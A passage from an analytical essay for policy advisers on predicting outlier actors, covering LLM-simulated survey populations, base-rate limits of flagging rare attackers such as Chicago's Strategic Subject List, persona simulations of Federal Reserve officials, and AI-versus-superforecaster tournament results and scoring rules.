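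Ordinary survey questions cannot reveal outlier actors. On a scale from 1 to 7 with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the highest answer is only two standard deviations from the mean. Someone who strongly dislikes a toll and someone who will spend the next five years fighting it in court both answer 7. To tell them apart, the adviser has to ask about behaviour measured without an upper limit, such as hours or money given to a cause.

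Even a simulation with the right spread of opinions would not have the right spread of influence. The owner of the 4,000 delivery vans may have average views on traffic. A simulated New Yorker can hate the toll but have no power to cancel it. Governor Hochul had that power, and she had long supported the toll in public. Outlier actors depend on strategy, resources or position, which a wider distribution of answers does not supply. The adviser has to add such actors deliberately, as with the extreme agent in a rule-based model.

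### The case for simulated populations

The best-known result in favour of digital twins comes from Park and colleagues' interviews. Because people do not always answer the same question the same way, the researchers asked each participant the same questions again two weeks later and divided the twin's accuracy by the participant's own consistency. A score of 1 means the twin predicted the participant's answers as well as the participant's own earlier answers did. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, twins built from the interviews scored 0.83. Twins built from both interviews and survey data scored 0.86, while models prompted with demographic facts scored 0.74. The interviews therefore gave the twins information about individuals that a few demographic facts did not.

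This score still has the weakness of any accuracy measure, because a demographic prompt already reaches 0.74. The twins also scored lower, at 0.66, in economic games, where people make choices about money instead of answering familiar survey questions. Park and colleagues reported a much higher correlation than Peng and colleagues did, but they calculated it across all the questions for one person, not across people for one question. A twin can achieve a high correlation across questions by agreeing with the statements that nearly everyone agrees with. An adviser who wants to know which residents would resist a policy needs the correlation across people.

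For many decisions, though, the average or the ranking is enough. The literature review *synthetic respondents* lists a 2025 study in which simulated consumers ranked personal care products with 90 percent of the reliability people show when they answer twice. The simulated answers varied too little to measure how much people liked each product, but a company deciding which version to launch needs only the ranking. The same may be true of an agency choosing among three drafts of a letter.

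Simulations can also do reasonably well on questions that pollsters ask often. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* reports an error of about 4 percentage points for Donald Trump's approval rating in an earlier test, though the model did badly on less common questions. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in the results. In Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, the simulated polls missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points in a typical race, compared with 6.4 points for polling averages from the same day. A defender of simulated polls could reasonably call that close, and with only 14 races, the size of the difference is uncertain.

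Very large simulations also let an adviser include rare types of resident, such as night-shift nurses who drive in from Staten Island, in numbers that no affordable survey could match. *GTA* covers a whole city, and *MetaPersona* can create a population of any size. However, increasing the size of a simulation reduces only random error. If the model itself is off by a third of a standard deviation, a million personas will share that error.

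### Which repairs work

Giving the model more information about each person improves its predictions about individuals. It raised the correlation slightly in Peng and colleagues' study and a great deal in Kinzinger and Hartmann's. With the full survey history, all three German models were more accurate when the prompt contained the original questions and answers rather than a written summary. Letting the models reason before answering tended to raise the correlation but not the accuracy. More information does not reliably make the simulated people vary enough, since the twins that varied too little on 154 outcomes already had 500 answers each.

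Changing the model has not helped much. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and several Gemini models, including Gemini 3 Pro, but GPT-4.1 with the temperature at 0 gave the best results overall, with a correlation of 0.232. A temperature of 0 also removes random variation, so it may make the simulated population more uniform even as it helps to predict individuals. Models have improved a great deal since then, but Ratto's results from December 2026 suggest that the problem remains.

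Verasight has run four studies of whether AI answers can replicate those of real people. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* calls the results of the first three largely discouraging. For the fourth, the firm built the strongest simulated poll it could and compared the answers with its own survey data. It found that simulated samples can reproduce the broad partisan pattern on a few prominent political questions, but fail on almost everything else and on subgroups. Verasight concludes that simulated samples are "predictions, not measurements of public opinion".

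The evidence on fine-tuning is mixed. Kinzinger and Hartmann cite a study by Kolluri and colleagues (2025), who trained two open models on 2.9 million answers from 210 social science experiments. On studies outside the training data, the models matched the distribution of people's answers 12 to 13 percent better than GPT-4o. But when Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on their own survey data, it did not beat the ordinary version, and twins based on Centaur did worse. Fine-tuning may teach a model more about how a population varies than about any one person.

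An adviser could also stretch the simulated answers away from their mean until the dispersion ratio is 1. This can restore the number of extreme answers, but it mostly assigns them to the wrong people. If twins and people both follow normal distributions and correlate at 0.2, a person whose twin is three standard deviations above the mean is, on average, only 0.6 standard deviations above it. The chance that this person is also beyond three standard deviations is about 1 in 140, compared with about 1 in 16 at a correlation of 0.59. Stretching may therefore help an adviser estimate how many people hold extreme views, but not identify who they are.

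The more promising fixes use real people's answers to correct the simulated ones. Leng and colleagues (2024), whose method Kinzinger and Hartmann describe, give more weight to simulated answers that are too rare and less to those that are too common. If 10 percent of real people strongly oppose a policy but only 2 percent of the simulated ones do, each simulated opponent counts five times. Reweighting brings the distribution of answers closer to the real one, but it cannot restore a view that no simulated person holds.

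M. Wang and colleagues (2026) combine simulated choices with real ones in a single estimate. In two studies where consumers chose between versions of a product, this cut the amount of survey data they needed by 25 to 80 percent. The method suits an adviser who can afford a small survey but not a large one.

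## Deciding whether to look for the outliers in advance

An adviser who learns that one person could reverse a recommendation will want to know who that person is. Sometimes that is already public, as it was with the governor of New York in May 2024, and the adviser only had to watch what she said and what pressures she faced. But finding an unknown resident who will attack a train station, or whose videos will turn half a city against a vaccine, means searching the whole population for someone who may have done nothing unusual so far.

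### Ten people in a million

Suppose 10 people in a city of a million will carry out an attack, and a test gives the right answer for 99 percent of attackers and 99 percent of everyone else. On average, it flags 9.9 of the 10 attackers and 1 percent of the other 999,990 residents, or about 10,000 people. A flagged person therefore has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an attacker.

In general, if a share p of the population will act, and the test flags a share s of those people and a share f of everyone else, the chance that a flagged person will act is

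ps / (ps + f(1 − p))

When p is as low as 1 in 100,000, the share of flagged people who are attackers depends almost entirely on f, the false positive rate. Catching all ten attackers in a population of one million instead of 9.9 barely changes that share. For half of the flagged people to be attackers, the test could wrongly flag only about ten residents, so it would have to clear about 99.999 percent of innocent people. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether a test is useful here, since a test that flags nobody is also right 99.999 percent of the time.

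The list still has some value because it cuts the search from a million people to about 10,000 and keeps nearly all the attackers. If a second 99 percent test made mistakes unrelated to those of the first, applying it to the list would leave about 110 people, ten of them attackers. In practice, both tests would probably use similar records, so both would flag an innocent person whose records were odd.

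### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

In March 2013, the Chicago Police Department gave its district commanders a list of 426 people at high risk of involvement in gun violence. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology had estimated the risk that people with arrest records would be killed, not the risk that they would kill someone, by counting each person's links to homicide victims. A person was linked to a victim if police had once arrested the two together, or had arrested each of them with the same third person.

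*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the list's first year for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Choosing people for the list at random would have made the fairest test, but the department refused to do so. It had left some high scorers off the list, however, so the researchers could build a comparison group from 17,754 unlisted people with links to a victim. They gave more weight to those most like the listed people in age, arrests and risk score.

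Three of the 426 became homicide victims that year, a rate of 0.7 percent, compared with 0.4 percent of the unlisted people with links. That is well over a hundred times the rate for residents without a criminal record. Yet the list did not include 402 of the city's 405 victims, and 423 of the people on it survived the year.

Being on the list made no statistically significant difference to people's risk of being shot or killed, relative to the comparison group. Homicides in the city fell by about four a month when the list was introduced, but the decline had already begun. The researchers found a similar or larger fall when they moved the start date to any of the previous six months.

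Listed people were, however, 2.88 times as likely as the comparison group to be arrested for a shooting. The numbers are small, nine people against five, and an arrest does not prove guilt. The police told the researchers that after a shooting they looked for possible suspects in the list, which came from a model of who might be killed.

The pilot was a poor test of prevention, because commanders received almost no guidance on what to do with the names. More than two-thirds of the presentations at the department's performance meetings did not mention the list, and most officers just contacted the people on it more often. A list combined with real help might do better. The model also improved. Its developers reported that 29 percent of the 400 people a later version ranked highest became involved in gun violence within 18 months. The closest figure for the pilot is 6.8 percent within a year,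 counting people who were shot or arrested for a shooting. So prediction can work moderately well for a fairly common outcome in a high-risk group, but finding ten people in a million is much harder.

### What more data can add

Chicago's first model used only two variables, so its errors might not show much about how well a better model could do. The Fragile Families Challenge tested this with far more information. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes how 160 teams tried to predict how life would turn out for American families with a child born around 2000. The teams had 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, from interviews, tests and home visits between the child's birth and age nine. They also saw how half the families were doing when the child was 15, and had to predict six outcomes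 for the others, including school grades, eviction and a caregiver's layoff.

The organisers scored each entry by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average for every family. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple regression with four variables did almost as well. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the truth, and their largest errors tended to be for the families furthest from the average, which are the cases an adviser searching for outliers wants to find. For example, the teams did badly on the families that lost their homes.

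Newer machine-learning methods and much larger datasets have not removed the problem. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict*, describe a contest in which 147 researchers predicted which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams could use government records on about 6 million people. The best model based on those records identified 64 percent of the people who had a child and 91 percent of those who did not. A conventional method based on decision trees did slightly better than both a language model fine-tuned on written life histories and a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) trained on sequences of life events. More records would probably not help much, since adding training cases beyond about 100,000 brought only marginal gains.

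Attacks are much rarer than births. A test for attackers with the same error rates would flag about 90,000 innocent people in the city of a million and still miss three or four of the ten attackers.

Some of the error in the Dutch contest comes from chance. To estimate how much, Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which births depended only on age, partnership, intentions and luck in conception and pregnancy. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of real cases that a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct, and equals 1 for a perfect model. Chance alone limited the score to between 0.88 and 0.96 for the government records, while the best real model scored 0.59. Better data or methods might close part of that gap, unless other kinds of luck account for it.

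The most useful extra information came from asking people about their plans. The best model based on a survey of only 1,382 people scored 0.76, and a model that used only their stated intentions to have children scored 0.64. The two contests are not exactly comparable, because births were more common in the survey sample, but the survey model still scored higher after adjustments for this. Someone planning an attack, however, is unlikely to disclose it in a survey.

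Some outliers could not be identified in advance even with perfect information about the person. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts set up a website, Music Lab, where 14,341 participants could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned the others to eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in each world, so the experiment ran eight times from the same starting point.

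Seeing other people's choices made success more unequal in all eight worlds. It also made success less predictable, because the same song could do well in one world and badly in another. Both effects grew in a second experiment, where the site listed the songs in order of popularity. Quality, measured by a song's popularity among people who chose independently, still mattered. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

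Music Lab was about songs, and real markets also have critics and advertising. But a campaigner against a vaccine also becomes influential partly because people copy one another. This may mean that an adviser could identify a few hundred people who might become influential but couldn't predict which one will.

### Imitating known leaders

When a leader is already known, the adviser can skip the search and try to predict what that person will do. Language models look well suited to this because many leaders leave a long public record. The CIA has built a chatbot that lets analysts question virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers, according to The Star's *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025).

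The US Federal Reserve allows a stricter test because its interest-rate committee announces a decision eight times a year. In *A Persona-based Rate Action Index*, Helm and Dassori built personas of 17 of the committee's 19 participants, using 24,333 extracts from their speeches, testimony and meetings. The personas imitated the officials well. Given a persona's answer, a classifier could name the right official 48 percent of the time on average, compared with 6 percent by chance. The classifier could distinguish a persona's statements from the official's real ones only slightly better than it could distinguish two sets of the official's real statements from each other.

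To predict decisions, the researchers told each persona the current inflation, unemployment and interest rates, measured how far its answers leaned towards higher or lower rates, and averaged the results. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted a rise, a cut or no change at the 32 meetings from 2022 to 2025.

| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Repeat the previous decision | 78% |
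| Average leaning of the personas | 69% |
| Leaning of the chair's persona alone | 69% |
| Ask each persona to vote | 53% |
| Always predict no change | 47% |

Predicting that the committee would repeat its previous decision was more accurate than using the personas, although that method is always wrong when the committee changes course. The committee changed course seven times, and the personas predicted two of those changes. They predicted none of the six cuts. The language model's training data ran to late 2023, so it may have included the outcomes of some earlier meetings. On later meetings alone, the personas did no better than always predicting no change. The model was GPT-4o mini, a small one from 2024, and a current model might do better. In the personas' favour, the index tracked the interest rate eight meetings ahead much better than it tracked the current rate, so it may be a better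 guide to a committee's general direction than to its next decision.

*FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) simulated the same committee and did much better. Its language-model agents read economic data, debated and voted, and it reported 93.75 percent accuracy for 2023 and 2024, which is 15 of the 16 scheduled meetings. Predicting the same direction as at the previous meeting would have been right for 12, so the simulation's advantage was three meetings. That advantage could also reflect memorized outcomes if the model's training data covered those years. A fair test would record the predictions before the meetings take place.

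Other projects predict something easier than a leader's next major decision. McGuinness (2025), in *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress*, describes models that write convincing tweets for members of Congress and uses those tweets to predict their votes. A vote in Congress is a choice between known options, and a member's party is a strong predictor of that choice. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), models play the finance chiefs of particular companies and estimate how optimistic each one is. They perform best when the prompt includes the executive's own earlier survey answers, so they still depend on a real person continuing to answer surveys. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) simulates governments instead of named leaders, and its prompt restricts the model to a list of actions for each government, so the model can't choose an option that its designers left out.

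An adviser most needs a prediction when a leader is about to break with the past, as Governor Hochul did, and the Federal Reserve personas were weak at those moments. It is also easier to imitate a leader's speech than to know what the leader hears in private. A persona can still help draft objections the leader might raise or suggest reasons to change course. The adviser should treat its answer as one possibility to plan for, and should not drop an option because the persona rejected it.

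### The case against flagging people, and the reply

Flagging an official means recording what the holder of a public office might do, but police may visit a private person who is flagged. In the city of a million, about 10,000 innocent people would be on the list, and the police would have no simple way to tell them apart from the ten attackers.

The search also requires surveillance of everyone else. To score a million people, a government must collect and link records on all of them, and those records remain available for other uses after the search ends. Saunders and colleagues note that judges eventually review arrests but had not reviewed the use of predictions to choose people for extra police attention. About 77 percent of the people on Chicago's list were African American, and journalists asked whether the programme amounted to racial profiling.

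A label can also produce the evidence that seems to confirm it. If police look first at listed people after each shooting, they will arrest more of them, even if listed and unlisted people commit the same number of shootings. A model trained on those arrests would then give listed people higher scores. The extra shooting arrests in Chicago are consistent with the first part of this loop, but they could mean that the list helped police find real offenders. Saunders and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right, partly because they lacked the shooting date for four of the nine listed people whom police arrested.

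Defenders of such lists reply that missing an attacker can be far worse than bothering an innocent person. The criminologist Richard Berk has argued that a high rate of false alarms can be acceptable for this reason. The argument is sound within limits. If a flagged person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an attacker, and the follow-up always stops attackers, flagging does more good than harm only if an attack would do about 1,000 times as much harm as flagging does to one innocent person. If the follow-up stops only one attacker in ten, the ratio has to be about 10,000. Chicago's follow-up had no measurable protective effect. A discreet check of a licence application might meet the required ratio when the attack could kill hundreds, but months of surveillance or detention almost certainly would not.

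Targeted inquiry is better justified when people have already done something specific, such as making a threat or buying an unusual quantity of explosives. Police have had some success with focused deterrence programmes, which concentrate on small groups of active offenders. Saunders and colleagues cite a review that found these programmes promising for reducing violence in a community. Police and residents had picked out the groups from what they knew of them, without a predictive model. Investigating a known threat doesn't require scoring the whole population.

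### When to list positions and capabilities

This kind of evidence helps by shrinking the group that has to be tested. The table applies the same 99 percent test to three groups, each assumed to contain all ten attackers. The sizes of the smaller groups are invented.

| Group searched | Size | People flagged | Share of flagged people who will attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All residents | 1,000,000 | About 10,000 | 0.1% |
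| People with access to the necessary materials | 10,000 | 110 | 9% |
| People with access who have also made a threat | 1,000 | 20 | 50% |

An adviser can often stop at the second row without testing anyone. If an attack requires a particular material, the adviser can list the places that hold it and recommend locks, records and a second signature for each withdrawal. These measures apply equally to everyone with access, so nobody is accused, and they work even against an attacker no model would have flagged.

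The same approach suits political power. For the New York toll, a list of offices, such as the governor's office and the federal transport department, would remain valid after an election. The adviser should add an officeholder's name when that person's own views could change the decision, and should then record their public statements and the known pressures on them, not a personality profile. If specific evidence points to a private person, the adviser should pass it to an authority that can investigate under legal supervision.

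Listing the people who have a capability works only while few people have it. If AI gave ten times as many people the means to carry out the attack, the group would grow to 100,000 and the same test would flag about 1,010 people, of whom 1 percent would be attackers. That assumes the number of attackers stays at ten, which is optimistic. Anyone with a phone can already post false news, so a list of everyone capable of it would cover most of the population. In such cases the adviser should assume that somebody will act and compare the policies on that basis.

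## Reading the results of forecasting tournaments

An adviser who knows which officials could overturn a policy still has to judge how likely they are to do it. Much of the evidence on how well people or AI systems can make such judgements comes from forecasting tournaments, in which they give probabilities for future events and receive a score once the outcomes are known.

### How a tournament scores a forecast

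The organisers write a question with a deadline, such as whether New York will start charging drivers by 30 June, and set a precise rule for deciding the answer. Each entrant gives a probability, and in some contests entrants can revise it until the question closes.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no event, *Is The Wisdom of Crowds Prone to Exaggeration?* defines it as

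B = (q − f)²

where q is the forecast and f is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecast of 90 percent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25. Some tournaments add up the errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score, so an adviser should check which version a report uses.

A score on a single question means little, because events correctly given a 90 percent chance still fail to happen one time in ten. Organisers therefore average scores over many questions.

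### From expert judgement to superforecasters

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed about how the Cold War was going. He collected testable predictions from a wide range of experts, waited to see which came true, and published the results in 2005. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports that the specialists did barely better than random guessing. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one big theory.

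From 2011 to 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence services ran a tournament in which five teams forecast the answers to hundreds of geopolitical questions. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and won. It called the most accurate 2 percent of them superforecasters and put them into teams of their own.

Superforecasters' success was not just luck. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) compared ordinary forecasting polls with prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, at prices that serve as probabilities. The two methods were equally good at identifying people who would go on forecasting well. Superforecasters typically start from a base rate (how often similar events have happened), break the question into parts, and revise their answer often and in small steps. Working together also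 helps. *Not So Fast* (2026) cites randomised trials in which teams consistently beat individuals. Its publisher, Good Judgment, is the company that grew out of the project and sells superforecasters' services.

### AI on ForecastBench

Tetlock is now president of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a continuing test of AI forecasting called ForecastBench. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that models cannot have memorised the answers, because nobody knows them yet. Half of the questions come from databases on subjects such as armed conflict and share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. ForecastBench adjusts the Brier score for question difficulty and converts the adjusted score, B, to an index, 100 × (1 − √B), on which 100 is perfect and a constant forecast of 50 percent scores 50.

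In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines the forecasts of several models. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap like theirs would arise by chance 41 percent of the time. By October, according to Harford, superforecasters scored 68.9 and the best specialised AI systems 68.8. Members of the public averaged 62.8, and language models without special tuning scored just over 61.

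The institute cautioned that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time. It also noted that the rankings may shift as more questions resolve, and that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, unlike in their usual work. It also argues that many questions taken from markets, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, need data more than judgement. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports a superforecaster's concern that, with so many AI entries, one would eventually pass the human mark by chance.

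Good Judgment also suspects that some systems mostly copy the market. Entrants see a market price for each market question, and one older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) examined 527 entries and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. None was demonstrably more accurate after allowing for the number of tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 on market questions without the price and 68.1 with it, while submitting the price as the forecast would have scored 70.9. The superforecasters also saw the prices, so possible copying is a reason to distrust high scores from people as well as AI.

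The institute planned to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in autumn 2026. Harford wrote in mid-October that it was still gathering human forecasts, and it does not appear to have published the results by early December.

### People and bots on the same questions

The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem of an old baseline by giving people and AI systems the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, describes the contest of spring 2026. Ten professionals, whom Metaculus had chosen for their record on the site, and the ten best bots answered 99 shared questions. For each question, Metaculus combined the forecasts of each team and calculated

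100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

using the probabilities that the teams had given to the outcome that actually happened. A score of 0 means that the teams did equally well. The bots averaged −1.25, with a 95 percent interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals' lead could easily be chance.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) reports an even smaller gap. The last column of the table converts each score into a ratio, which is the probability the bots typically gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability the professionals gave it.

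| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability relative to professionals' |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 89% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 91% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 84% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% |

The best individual forecasters are still human, since four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, but that was down from nine in the spring. Bots have also done well in open contests. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported in August that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, including first. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, says an agent can do a week of human research in half an hour. One agent read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian electoral board's files. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander,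 2026) concludes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, and that general-purpose models are about six months behind specialised ones.

An adviser can treat the best AI systems as roughly equal to skilled human forecasters on the short-term questions typical of forecasting tournaments. But average scores on those questions may not show how well the systems predict the behavior of an outlier actor.

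### Why rare events hardly affect the score

Suppose an event has a true probability p and a forecaster says q. The Brier score is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not, so its expected value is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The term p(1 − p) reflects luck, which no forecaster can remove. The term (p − q)² is the penalty for getting the probability wrong. Because that error is squared, an error of two percentage points adds only 0.0004 to the expected score.

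If an event happens 2 percent of the time, a forecaster who always says 0 percent has an expected score of 0.0200, and a perfect forecaster, who says 2 percent, has an expected score of 0.0196. On ForecastBench's index, without the adjustment for difficulty, these scores convert to 85.9 and 86.0.

A contest of normal length would not reliably separate the two forecasters. Over 100 independent questions of this kind, the forecaster who says 0 percent has a 13 percent chance of winning (if none of the events happens) and a 27 percent chance of tying (if exactly one does). The expected gap between their scores reaches twice its standard error only after about 800 questions.

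Two forecasters who give an event a 2 percent and a 0 percent chance can have almost the same score but lead to opposite advice. Suppose the event is a governor cancelling a programme, which would waste £1 billion, and a £10 million precaution would prevent the loss. The precaution is worth buying if the chance is 2 percent, because the expected loss is £20 million, but not if it is 0 percent.

Metaculus's logarithmic rule is stricter. A team that gave no chance to something that happened would receive an infinitely bad score. If events happen 2 percent of the time, a forecaster who gives them a 0.2 percent chance scores, on average, 2.8 points a question lower than one who gives them 2 percent, a gap more than twice the professionals' lead in the spring. An adviser who cares about rare events should prefer logarithmic scores, provided the contest included enough such events for the average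 to be informative.

The organisers of the US intelligence tournament chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10 and 90 percent, so the original superforecasters earned their reputation on moderately uncertain events. ForecastBench has many more questions on which one outcome is very likely. Dominus found that half of the benchmark's market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100 percent. But ForecastBench's index is based on the Brier score, which errors on these questions barely affect.

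Forecasts can be well calibrated on average and still be systematically wrong in some areas. Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 30 percent chance happen about 30 percent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. *The knowability of the future* examined about a million prediction-market contracts and found them highly calibrated on average. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), which seems to describe the same study, mentions systematic errors in some highly consequential areas.

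A prediction market can be calibrated overall and still understate the risk of events that depend on one person's decision. Suppose a market assigns a 2 percent probability to every unlikely event. Four-fifths of these events are routine and happen 1 percent of the time, while the rest depend on one person's decision and happen 6 percent of the time. Overall, 2 percent of the events happen, so the market is perfectly calibrated, but its forecast for the events that depend on one person is a third of the true rate.

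Scores on yes-or-no questions also don't measure how much damage an event does. This omission is central to a dispute between Nassim Taleb and Tetlock about how useful forecasts are.

### The weight on the status quo

Metaculus tells its own bots, in a standard prompt, that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This is good advice on average. In the spring contest, 67 percent of the yes-or-no questions resolved as "no". In the Federal Reserve simulations, predicting that the committee would repeat its previous decision was also more accurate than consulting its simulated members. In *Automated Oracle*, accelxr reviews experiments in which elaborate prompts mostly failed to improve AI forecasts, while prompts that started from base rates helped a little.

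The advice becomes harmful when one actor breaks the pattern. Suppose a governor reverses a policy in one month out of 20. A forecaster who gives a 5 percent chance of reversal every month has an average Brier score of 0.0475. A second forecaster notices that reversals happen only in months of political tension, which make up five of the 20, and gives 20 percent in those months and 0 percent in the others, for an average score of 0.0400. The difference in scores is small, but only the second forecaster gives the adviser any indication of when to prepare. A rule about the status quo that pulled the forecast in tense months back down to 5 percent would remove this information.

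An adviser should choose a type of question before knowing the answers, such as those that depend on one person's decision, and compare forecasters' scores on all questions of that type, including the many where nothing happened. If the adviser counted only the months when a governor reversed a policy, a forecaster who predicted a reversal every month would look best.

### Forecasts of one leader's decision

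According to Good Judgment, the Financial Times compared forecasts of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions from an AI system, the market and superforecasters, starting with the November 2024 decision. The AI system matched the market, and its written reasoning shows it relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment reports that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100 percent, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system was at times below 90.

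These differences in Brier score are small, about 0.01 or less for the market. The AI system also made its forecasts after the events, with controls to keep later information out. *AI forecasting in 2026*, which reviews Metaculus's analyses, warns that such tests are prone to leaks and does not accept them as proof of parity.

Good Judgment's other example is the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when futures traders increasingly bet that the Federal Reserve would stop raising rates. Superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts, and they were right, because the status quo held and the traders had overreacted to dramatic news. But the Federal Reserve usually signals its intentions, so neither example shows that superforecasters can foresee a leader's break with the past.

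Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was such a break. The American and British governments had warned of it for weeks, using intelligence about Russia's preparations, but many other observers doubted it would happen. General Thierry Burkhard, then head of the French armed forces, later told Le Monde that France's services had thought the cost of conquering Ukraine would deter Russia and that Russia had other options. They were right that the cost would be enormous, but they wrongly assumed that Vladimir Putin would weigh it as most leaders would.

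Russia's invasion of Ukraine is some evidence that specific information about the decision-maker can matter more than general forecasting skill. In January 2022, a forecast based on how often invasions happen would have put the probability low, and a skilled forecaster would have raised it as troops gathered at the border. How far to raise it depended mostly on how much to trust governments that would not publish all their evidence. One case cannot show who forecasts such decisions best, because even a good forecaster will sometimes give a low probability to something that happens.

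More recent contests include similar questions. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) notes that the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup included a question on whether the United States would attack Iran. People took the first two places and an AI system came third, but these rankings depend on the whole set of questions, so they do not show who best predicted the president's decision.

### When skilled forecasters and experts disagree

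Forecasters have no series of past cases to learn from for the gravest risks. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters answered 172 questions (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Many of the questions concerned threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Participants forecast alone, then debated in teams, and earned rewards for both persuasive arguments and accurate forecasts.

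Months of debate did little to narrow the gap between superforecasters' and experts' estimates. The median superforecaster gave a 9 percent chance that a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the median expert gave 20 percent. For human extinction by 2100, the figures were 1 percent and 6 percent.

One way to choose between the superforecasters and the experts is to compare their accuracy so far. On 38 shorter-term questions that resolved by mid-2025, the two groups did about equally well, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Both underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. For instance, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance of happening by 2025, and experts had given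 it 8.6 percent.

Even a clear win on those questions would not settle the dispute about extinction. If the true risk is 6 percent, a forecast of 1 percent worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0025. The expected gap would reach twice its standard error only after about 360 independent questions of this kind, and human extinction provides one. The adviser has to judge the arguments, or choose a policy that is acceptable under both estimates.

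Forecasters' underestimation of AI matters for outlier actors because AI may increase what a small group can do. Forecasters have continued to underestimate it since 2022. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench benchmark by 2028, but the institute announced probable parity five months later. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, that year. AI solved one before the year ended. Advisers should probably assume that forecasts of what AI will let a small group do are too low, at least until forecasters show that they have corrected the error.

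### Social scientists' forecasts of societal change

Outcomes that depend on millions of people should be easier to predict than a president's decision. Igor Grossmann and colleagues tested this in two tournaments that began in 2020. They gave teams of social scientists past data on subjects such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias in the United States, and asked them to forecast each of the next 12 months. The first tournament received 359 forecasts from 86 teams, and the second, six months later, received 546 from 120 teams.

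On average, the social scientists' forecasts were no more accurate than those from simple statistical methods, such as assuming the latest value would continue or a trend would follow a straight line. They were also no more accurate than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. Teams did better if they had expertise in the subject, had members from several disciplines, used simpler models and relied on past data.

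The tournaments took place during a pandemic and a bitter presidential election, so their results may understate how well social scientists can forecast in calmer times. Still, they show that an adviser cannot blame every failed forecast on an outlier actor, because changes in average attitudes are hard to predict even without one. Before paying for an elaborate forecast of public opinion, the adviser should check that it is more accurate than extending the past trend in a straight line.

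### Giving the individual a separate question

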